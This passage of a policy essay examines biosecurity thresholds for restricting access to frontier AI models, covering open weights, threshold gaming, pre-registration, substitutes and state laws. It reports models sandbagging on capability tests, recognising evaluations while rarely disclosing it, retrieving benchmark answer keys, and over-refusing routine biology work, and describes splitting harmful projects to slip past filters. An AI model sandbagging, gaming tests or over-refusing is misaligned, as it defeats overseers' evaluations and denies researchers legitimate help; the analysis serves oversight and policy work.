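Malicious requests often look like legitimate ones, contrary to what the example assumes. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). The danger comes from small pieces of specialised help. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that someone can divide a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks.

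This can make a filter's accuracy on single requests misleading. Suppose a harmful project needs 20 answers, and each question looks so ordinary that the filter flags it only 1% of the time, the same rate as for legitimate requests. If the flags are independent, the filter has about an 18% chance of flagging at least one of the 20. A reviewer who saw that flag would probably take it for another false alarm. BioTIER doesn't measure this weakness, because it tests one request at a time.

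The remedy, as with insiders, is to monitor what an account does over time. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. That helps detect a project that takes a week, but if a project takes six months, the company would normally have only the latest month of traffic to examine.

A developer can also limit a user's access without banning them. Leong reports that Anthropic moved some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. This suits cases where the company can't tell what someone intends, because it denies an attacker the most useful help while still giving an honest researcher some.

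### Open weights

Like monitoring, a classifier works only when the developer runs the model. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse, but anyone with a copy can modify the model. Even unmodified, open-weight models refused less often on BioTIER. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the prompts it should have refused.

Open models also limit how much protection a filter on a closed model can give. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous or dual-use prompts in at least four runs out of ten. Using all 52 models raised the total only to 388, so a single permissive model undoes most of the protection that cautious developers provide. SecureBio says closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability, and concludes that even the strongest filters offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are available.

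That conclusion is too strong for the newest abilities. BioTIER shows that a weaker model will answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is as good as Mythos's would be. So a filter can still keep the public from using abilities that the best closed models have but open ones lack. If the four-month lead also holds in biology, the filter would delay wider access to each new ability by about four months. During that time vaccine makers and DNA suppliers could prepare, especially if they had verified access.

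To protect models with open weights, developers would have to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for material that models should refuse to give anyone. A user couldn't recover the missing knowledge by removing the model's refusals, but someone who had the excluded material could train the model on it, as researchers did with Evo 2.

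## Why thresholds can be arbitrary or gamed

Critics say the thresholds that decide who gets a model can be arbitrary or gameable. A threshold is arbitrary when the evidence doesn't favour it over a nearby one, and gameable when a company can stay under it without making its model any less risky. It can have one fault without the other. A limit of twice the baseline may be no better supported than 1.8 times and still be hard to evade, while a carefully derived limit can be gamed if the company may choose the test after the limit is set.

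### Where exactly to draw the line

The choice of a round number can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic set the warning line for its planning trials at double the score of people without the model. Neither Opus 4 nor Opus 4.5 reached it, but both would have crossed a line at 1.5 times that score. The expected-harm calculation can't settle where the line should be, because that depends on how many people attempt an attack.

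OpenAI's choice of 2021 as a baseline looks equally odd, but 2020 would give much the same answer, and it matters more that the date stays fixed. If each new model makes novices 1.3 times as successful as the last one did, a company that compares each model only with its predecessor will never see a doubling, although three generations together make novices 2.2 times as successful. The drawback of a fixed date is that a tester in 2026 will struggle to give a control group the tools of 2021, because ordinary search engines now return answers written by AI.

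Testing novices rather than experts has larger consequences. Anterola and colleagues sort possible attackers into four groups, from people with a basic science education to state programmes. They note that many tests measure help to novices, so it is hard to tell how close a model is to the upper thresholds. No record of attacks shows which group deserves the most attention. How much harm a threshold should require is equally unsettled. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths from one incident. Anterola and colleagues model far larger attacks, and they concede that a floor set for those would miss some attacks that the law covers.

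Much ordinary regulation also rests on conventions. Nobody can show that 30 miles an hour is safe on a town street and 31 is not. Drug regulators usually want a trial result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, but there is no natural reason to choose 5% over 4%. People accept these lines because an authority sets them in advance, applies them to everyone and can revise them. A stated line also gives outsiders a standard to cite. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit makes any later weakening visible, which a word like "severe" does not.

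Thresholds for biomedical AI are harder to review than speed limits, which a council can check by counting crashes before and after a change. Nobody can count the epidemics a threshold prevented, so a review has to rely on trials, attempted misuse and what freely available models can already do. A company that defends its threshold as a convention should therefore say when it will review it and what evidence it will consider. It can also make the threshold's exact position matter less by adding safeguards in steps, so that a model at 1.9 times the baseline isn't treated completely differently from one at 2.1.

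### Ways to stay under a line

Few of the ways to game a threshold need bad faith. A team with a release date can drift into most of them.

The simplest way to game a threshold is weak elicitation, which means testing a model without bringing out everything it can do. Companies' safety frameworks commonly call for thorough elicitation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but many of the measures in those frameworks are voluntary. The effort put into elicitation affects scores. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models can recognise tests, found that prompts chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. A company that reuses old prompts on a new model may therefore record a low score without intending to.

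A company can make a model look safer by choosing among tests after seeing the results. If a model sits exactly on the threshold and each of five independent tests has an even chance of placing it below, the chance that at least one does so is 97%. Results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, varied widely. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, scores on OpenAI's own tests for the High threshold fell slightly. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, SecureBio found mixed results, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. OpenAI published all of this, but a company that reported only one of the four results could have supported almost any conclusion about the model's risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests for High, the tests for Critical and those that are only informative. This sorting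 is useful if the company does it before running the tests.

A company can also reword the threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2 two weeks before it released Mythos 5, whatever its reasons. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic can change its contents at any time, so the policy depends on trust. Stelling and colleagues look for a log of changes with a justification for each. Without this record, they argue, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment.

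Training to the test is a particular problem for thresholds based on refusals, such as xAI's limit on how many restricted questions its models may answer. A model can learn to refuse questions worded like those in the test but still answer the same questions when they are worded differently. Familiarity with a test can also raise a model's score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes models that recognise a benchmark and retrieve its answer key, so their scores partly reflect skill at looking up answers. In biology, an inflated score could lead a company to restrict a model unnecessarily.

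Thresholds based on computing power give developers a reason to size a model just below them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU presumes that a general model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations could leave out 5% of the training data, finish under the EU line and have practically the same model. Such gaming is not a documented practice in biology, where even small models can be powerful.

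Finally, a company can separately test components that people will use together. Anterola and colleagues expect language models to help mostly with information, design tools with the biological agent itself, and automated laboratories with practical work. Gains at different stages multiply. If a language model raises the chance of success at one stage by half, and a design tool does the same at another, each stays under a limit of 2 times, but together they raise the overall chance to 2.25 times what it was. Some testers have begun to examine combinations. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which Sequitur Research used harmless organisms as stand-ins and measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself.

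### Models that recognise a test

A test can mislead even if the company does everything properly, because models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. Li and colleagues assembled 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models classify them. Each model's score is the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best in its family. Because the models were prompted to make this distinction, the scores don't measure how often they would make it unprompted.

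AI models seldom disclose that they have recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified when it was being tested 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A model's written reasoning is therefore becoming a less reliable way to tell whether it has recognized a test.

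Recognising a test changes how models behave, but not in a consistent direction. *The Evaluation Differential* cites experiments by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers introduced it. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

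OpenAI found the reverse when its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. The results depended most on what the model thought the test was about. When it guessed correctly, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test to real cases only roughly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them. However, a threshold compares a score with a fixed value, so a ranking alone is not enough to support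 one.

For a biological threshold, the worry is that a model will hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that a model could lower its score on a test of dangerous capabilities, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «κλέβει» στα τεστ* reports that in an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, a model deliberately answered several chemistry questions wrongly after learning the consequences of a very high score.

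The evidence that models deliberately underperform on biology tests is circumstantial. Zvi infers from the conflicting results for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model detected it was being tested and held back. That is possible, but the results might also conflict because the testers measured different skills or because Sequitur put more work into eliciting the model's capabilities.

The possibility of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, makes a low score weaker evidence that the model is below a threshold. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is over the threshold. Its test gives a high score to 90% of models that are over and a low score to 90% of models that are not. After a low score, the chance that the model is over falls to about 4.5%, which is low enough for a company that wants to be 95% sure its model is not over. If sandbagging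 means that the test catches only 60% of the models that are over, a low score leaves a 16% chance, which is too high for the company to rule it out. High scores are more reliable because a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks unless it has found the answers.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, but OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may recognise a test setting that the previous one did not. Li and colleagues have published their method as a tool, so a company can measure how recognisable a biology test is before relying on it.

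### Fixing the rules in advance

Pre-registration means writing down the test, the threshold and the consequence before anyone sees a result. This prevents developers from using tests selectively or rewording the criteria after seeing the results. Anthropic did part of this with its 2× threshold, but that threshold didn't force a decision on any model up to Opus 4.6.

Cybersecurity offers a clearer case. According to Anterola and colleagues, GPT-5.5 met a condition OpenAI had set in advance, and the company then added safeguards and launched a trusted access programme. About two weeks earlier, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done better on a simulated attack than GPT-5.5 later did, but this triggered no procedure because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

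Pre-registration is rigid, so it can bind a company to a test that has since saturated. One compromise is to let new evidence tighten restrictions on the current model but relax them only for the next. A harmless model with an unlucky score would then stay restricted for longer than it should.

A safety margin is a working threshold set below the real one. Stelling and colleagues want margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and measurement error is another reason. If errors are as large as in the earlier hypothetical trial, which had ten people per group, a company needs a measured ratio below about 1.5 to be 95% sure the true ratio is below 2. This is one principled reason to set the threshold at 1.5 rather than 2. With four times as many participants, the working threshold could rise to about 1.7, so a company that finds the margin too strict can pay for a larger trial.

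A safety margin seems the remedy most likely to have changed decisions in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frameworks with "alert thresholds" that give early warning. It also notes that in 2025 several developers announced that a model had set off such an alert, or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's precautionary treatment of Opus 4 and OpenAI's of ChatGPT agent worked much like a margin. The burden falls on researchers whose models turn out to have been harmless.

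### Several tests of different kinds

If a company relies on many tests, gaming one of them achieves less. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests in biology, from questions about faulty laboratory procedures to predictions of what a protein does. A company that uses several tests needs a rule for combining their results, and the choice of rule greatly affects which models are flagged. The table assumes eight independent tests, each of which wrongly flags 5% of models below the threshold and correctly flags 90% of those above it.

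| Restrict the model if | Models below the line restricted by mistake | Models above the line missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test flags it | 34% | Almost none |
| At least three tests flag it | 0.6% | Almost none |
| All eight tests flag it | Almost none | 57% |

The middle rule looks nearly perfect only because the tests are assumed to be independent. Real tests overlap, so three sets of written virology questions may all give wrong results for the same reason, especially if the model recognises all three as tests. Five tests of one kind therefore provide less evidence than a question set, a design task and a trial with people. Design tasks and trials are expensive, so companies run more question sets than trials.

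The disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra shows what a varied set of tests can reveal. The rating stayed at High, but according to Zvi, OpenAI said it was beginning to prepare for crossing its Critical threshold in biology and was working out four scenarios in detail.

### Private questions and outside testers

Keeping test questions private makes it harder for a developer to train on them and for a model to look up the answers. Turner reports that, for a test called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. The model has to estimate whether each experiment will support a given hypothesis.

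Such unpublished material is scarce and doesn't stay useful for long, because academics want to publish it. A small set of questions also gives imprecise scores. If Bio-Probe were 21 simple right-or-wrong questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and a set this small could hardly settle a close decision about access.

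Secrecy creates a further problem when it covers the standard as well as the questions. Outsiders can judge a threshold without seeing the questions, but they need to know what result counts as passing. The US government finalised a framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither officials nor companies had to publish results or say who took part.

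Outside evaluators can keep private tests that the company never sees, and they have less reason to want a low score. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biology test that led OpenAI to fix a safeguard. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported four days later that, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request on that test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection that the public would have needed only if the filters failed. The model's High rating did not change. A perfect score on the same test that exposed the fault is also weak evidence that the fault is gone. New questions would show whether the model also refuses requests that were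 not on the test.

SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. That was enough time to adjust a filter, but not to run a trial with human participants if the report had called for one.

It is also hard to keep testers independent of developers. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies could supply two-thirds of its resources. A lab that depends on developers for money and access could lose both by embarrassing them, though this won't necessarily bias its findings.

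OpenAI has also signed agreements with four groups, including Apollo and METR, to work inside the company. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The first assessments cover the models' alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they help little with biological thresholds.

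The results of an outside test before release also go out of date, as the July rerun of BioTIER showed, so SecureBio now repeats that test regularly. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' results stayed about the same between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%.

### Conditions for lifting a gate

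A company can also misuse a threshold by keeping a restriction after the reason for it has gone, perhaps because the restriction protects a paid product or because nobody wants to approve the release. The remedy is to state in advance what evidence would end the restriction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) comes closest to doing this. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. But the review depends on judgement rather than a fixed result, and it isn't specific to biology. Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology blocks in August on its own timetable.

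Fixed conditions for lifting a restriction also give a company that wants to sell its model a target, so any way of gaming a threshold becomes a way to lift the restriction. A condition that looked safe when the company wrote it may also look reckless a year later if a new design tool has made the model more dangerous. An expiry date would prevent a restriction from staying in place just because nobody reviewed it, without tying the company to a bad test. The restriction would lapse on that date unless the company published current evidence for keeping it, and vaccine researchers would at least know when to expect a decision.

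## When a restriction is worth its cost

Critics of a restriction often argue that it should end because someone else has published a model that gives the same help. An attacker can download that model and run it unmonitored, without applying to a trusted access programme, while a vaccine researcher has to fill in forms and wait to use the restricted model. If the two models are equally capable, the restriction burdens researchers without stopping any attackers.

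Researchers can download the open model too, which weakens this argument. If it is as good as the restricted one, they lose little by switching. If it is worse, the restriction hinders both researchers and attackers. Switching can be harder for researchers, because a small laboratory may have nobody who can run an open model, and a hospital may forbid its staff to use a foreign one, a rule that wouldn't bind attackers. A restriction can therefore still do more harm than good when a substitute exists, but the harm is smaller than critics suggest.

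A substitute can undermine a gate even if it is less capable than the restricted model. In the earlier worked example, a model added 0.0009 to the chance that an attack succeeds, and a good gate averted 8.1 expected deaths a year at a cost equivalent to four. Suppose an open model now adds 0.0006, and everyone the gate turns away uses it instead. The gate then averts only about 2.7 deaths a year and isn't worth having. But if researchers can also use the open model, and this halves what they lose, the cost of the gate falls from four to 2.5 and it is barely worth having again. The value of the gate therefore depends on how close the substitute is to the restricted model, and on how useful it is to attackers and to researchers.

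### What anyone can download

RAND tested several open-weight models for biological risk in a 2026 study. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biology, described their capabilities as "quite comparable to those of frontier models". Her team also found that removing the models' safeguards was easy and cheap. Many users lack the skill or motive to do this, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but a restriction is meant for the few who have both.

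The best-studied substitute is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates it about level with older closed models. It matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, overall and Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

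Estimates for biology are much vaguer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI also found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but CAISI checked only whether the model answered and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct.

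The cyber figures may not apply to biology. A developer can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check each answer in seconds, but checking advice about an experiment can take weeks in a laboratory. Open models might therefore catch up quickly on textbook biology but slowly on practical troubleshooting, which matters more to an attacker.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI recorded 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. A saturated test can therefore hide a large gap between two models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated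 in difficult tasks thought to bear on real-world risk. Open models could be "quite comparable" on most biology questions and still trail on the ones that access decisions should be based on.

For older capabilities, though, the critics are probably right. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports on research that AISI published in December 2025, in which non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. If GLM-5.2's overall lag of six months holds in biology, anyone could download a model that gives roughly the same quality of help by the summer of 2026. A company that restricts a new model only to withhold that help would then achieve very little.

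The leading versions of many specialised biological tools are already open, so open tools do not lag behind restricted ones. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that open tools and data, including those from universities, worry her more than those drug companies keep private. She also said that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, so there may still be capabilities worth restricting.

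Substitutes for restricted models will keep arriving. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act. In November 2026 the American company Reflection introduced its first open-weight model, Beam. By the company's own measure in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Beam's safeguards are a serious attempt, but they are no more durable than the ones RAND's team removed.

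Outsiders often can't tell how dangerous a new substitute for a restricted model is. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. A company that wants to drop a restriction because an equivalent model is available will therefore usually have to run its own tests on that model.

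### What a delay is worth

Supporters of gating reply that it delays attackers for as long as open models lag behind closed ones. A six-month lag would stop some attackers, because they would lose interest or be caught for something else before they could act. A patient group would attack six months later, with the same chance of success unless something had made the attack harder in the meantime.

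Delaying a patient attacker helps only as much as defences improve during the delay. Suppose better defences cut the attacker's chance of success by 20% a year. A six-month delay then lowers that chance by about 11%, and a two-year delay lowers it by 36%. If better defences cut it by only 2% a year, a six-month delay lowers it by about 1%.

On 18 August, RAND (2026) published a strategy of nine measures that could provide those defences. Guerra's team designed it for the worst cases, which RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. The last column of the table is this reference's own assessment.

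| Purpose | Measures | If the attacker uses an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Much weaker, since nobody can enforce conditions on a downloaded copy |
| Screen orders and customers for biological materials | 1 | Still works, if suppliers recognise the order |
| Deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response | 3 | Still works |
| Detect misuse by monitoring AI use and sharing warning signs | 2 | Monitoring fails, but suppliers and police may still see warning signs |

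At least four of the nine measures don't depend on which model the attacker used. Open weights are therefore a strong reason to spend more on those four, but a weaker reason to abandon access controls. RAND's researchers think access controls might stop a lone individual but not a state weapons programme.

Those defences are improving slowly. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that DNA screening can't rely on fixed lists once new organisms become easy to design, and that efforts to go beyond them are still early and could quickly fall behind. Detection is further along in Britain. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list rapid genetic testing for infections in National Health Service hospitals, a shared system for reporting threats and a network of forensic laboratories.

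RAND expects several of its measures to lose their effect if the United States acts alone, and some to take years to build. A lag of four to seven months is short by comparison. Restricting one model can give DNA suppliers enough time to update their software, but not enough for a country to build a new surveillance system. For that, companies would have to restrict each new model as it appeared, and the lag would have to last, which it may not. Filters on the training data of open biological tools also delay misuse. Undoing them has usually taken time and skill, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, but AI agents that write and run code could reduce the need for both.

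A restriction can also make an attacker harder to find. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could detect and ban the scientists it blocked in September partly because its models run on a system it oversees. Someone Claude refuses may switch to a model on their own computer, where no company will see what they ask. This is another reason to move a suspicious user to a weaker model, as Anthropic has done, instead of refusing outright, but it doesn't justify giving that user the strongest model in the hope of catching them.

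### When a rival releases first

Some companies' policies take substitutes into account. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

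Such a clause is reasonable for a single company, but its rivals can reason the same way. Once one company relaxes its safeguards, each of the others would add only a small risk by following and would lose customers by not following. They may all end up with looser safeguards than any of them would have chosen if the others had kept theirs.

The level of danger can also rise with each release. Suppose each company's policy lets it release a model without safeguards if a rival has already released a similar one, and that a model 10% more capable counts as similar. After eight such releases, each 10% more capable than the last, the capability available without safeguards has more than doubled, although every company has followed its policy.

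Competition doesn't always have this effect. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It could have justified publishing by pointing to several close rivals, such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 63 on an index where independent testers scored GLM-5.3 at 60. We don't know whether Z.ai would also delay a release over biological risk, which is harder to demonstrate.

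A better clause would count only open weights as a permanent change, because a rival that offers a dangerous model through its servers can still add a filter, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Pro between the two BioTIER runs. The clause should also require an outside tester to confirm that the other model gives the same help, and let the company relax its safeguards only for that help.

### What researchers lose

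The clearest measurements of how restrictions hinder legitimate research concern refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports tests of 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard in a realistic project. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often, so they hindered legitimate work while providing little protection.

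Even the lowest refusal rate is a nuisance in a long project. If a model has a 7% chance of refusing each step of a ten-step analysis, independently of the other steps, the analysis has about a 52% chance of stopping at least once. A scientist working interactively can rephrase the request or do that step by hand, but an automated analysis running overnight may fail.

It is harder to say how much this delays medicine. If a restriction holds up a treatment that will save 10,000 lives a year, each day of delay leads to about 27 deaths, more than three times as many as the gate in the worked example prevents in a year. But in Righetti's scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, and a gate that prevented 90% of them would save slightly more lives each year than a full year's delay to that treatment would lose. Large drug companies can usually pass the vetting, so the treatments most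 at risk of delay are those that depend on someone who can't.

Restrictions also make results harder to reproduce. If a laboratory publishes a finding made with a restricted model, readers without access can't repeat the analysis. Readers with access may have trouble too, because developers update and retire the models they host, while a downloaded model stays the same. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that open weights let independent researchers study and stress-test a system directly. Developers of restricted models could make results easier to reproduce by keeping old versions available and giving a paper's reviewers temporary access, though neither would help someone who wanted to build on the work.

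Restrictions can hurt poorer institutions most, partly because vetting tends to favour well-known ones and partly because poorer ones may depend on cheaper open models. On the index that ranked GLM-5.3, each task cost $0.68 with that model and $2.34 with Claude Opus 5, so 10,000 tasks would cost $6,800 or $23,400. A university with little money may be able to afford only the open model, whether or not the better one is restricted. Restricting the better model therefore does such a university little harm today, but banning open weights would do it a great deal.

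Some people would accept serious harm to keep model weights open. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives a very uncertain estimate that open models able to help amateurs significantly with bioweapons might cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. It still concludes that the benefits would be greater, mainly because open models would reduce a larger future risk that people lose control of AI. That conclusion depends on comparing two quantities that nobody can measure, and the deaths would come first. The post does not advocate releasing such models.

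### Giving defenders a head start

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as those the attackers use. A break-in that month at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a good example of this need. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face staff tried to investigate, safeguards on leading closed models misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it, so they turned to open models.

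The argument is weaker in biology. A software company can fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every customer, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about a RAND analysis, describes biology as favouring attackers in nearly every respect, the exception being defenders' better access to tools and knowledge. Giving defenders new models first preserves that advantage, part of which would be lost if every model were published immediately.

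Giving defenders early access also makes a delay more useful. In the earlier example, six months of improving defences cut a patient attacker's chance of success by about 11%. If the restricted model lets defenders do a year's work in those six months, the cut is 20%. A restriction that also excludes vaccine makers and DNA suppliers loses this benefit.

In October 2026 the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, the largest attempt so far to organise such access. It will be an independent non-profit, according to a government description republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Both would still help against an attacker with an open model. The lab will also help Britain's medicines regulator prepare for health emergencies. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m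 on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the government is spending another £65 million on surveillance and countermeasures.

OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits pay for running models but not for freezers, technicians or clinical trials, so the lab will have to fund its physical work from the government's £100 million and whatever philanthropists add.

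The lab has not produced anything yet, and the government still has to explain much of how it will operate. The lab is unlikely to develop a vaccine before open models catch up with the models it starts with, so its advantage will last only if the companies give it each new model early. They have the most reason to do so while the lab is new and popular with ministers. A written commitment to provide future models would therefore be worth more than additional credits.

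Defenders outside Britain need access too. An outbreak could start anywhere, and a public health laboratory in a poor country may be the first to detect it. Guerra points to human genome data as a precedent, because managed access there protects people's privacy without blocking legitimate research.

### When to lift a restriction

A company should stop restricting a capability once an open model gives people the same help. To check this, the same testers should compare both models, trying equally hard to get the best performance from each, on tasks where strong models still score differently. Matching scores on a saturated exam aren't enough, and a rival's hosted model shouldn't count. The company can keep its restrictions on other capabilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle biological tasks, also suggests treating capabilities separately. It recommends safeguards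 for everyone against help with evading DNA screening, but tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots.

A restriction should also be lifted if a large enough trial shows that the model adds too little to an attacker's chances to justify the restriction's drawbacks. Better defences can also make a restriction unnecessary, even if the model is just as capable. The company should say in advance which defence it is waiting for and how well it must work. For DNA screening, the measure could be the share of suspicious test orders that suppliers catch. The test would have to cover suppliers in many countries, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen orders.

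The burden on researchers can be reason enough to change a restriction. If a filter blocks ordinary biology as often as concealed hazards, the company should replace it. If it can't build a better one, it should narrow the filter to the few subjects where a single dangerous answer would do the most harm.

A company can reverse a decision to lift a restriction on a hosted model. It can open the capability to all users, watch for misuse for several months, and restore the checks if it finds any. Publishing the weights calls for much stronger evidence because it can't be undone. The company should publish them only if equally dangerous weights are already public, or if the defences would hold against whatever someone could retrain the model to do. Until one of those conditions is met, a company that no longer sees a reason to vet users can offer the model to everyone through its own servers.

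## Who sets the threshold and who enforces it

A company usually doesn't need permission to lift a restriction or to decide not to impose one. As of December 2026, three US states and the European Union have laws on the most powerful general models, but none sets a level of biological capability at which a developer must restrict access. Instead, the laws require large companies to set their own thresholds and follow them.

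### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon.

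These figures give the size of the harm but not its probability. One company might estimate the yearly chance of such an attack at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, and the law doesn't settle whether either risk is "material". It also doesn't specify which capabilities a model would need to pose such a risk. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds, so OpenAI can use High and Anthropic can use CB-1.

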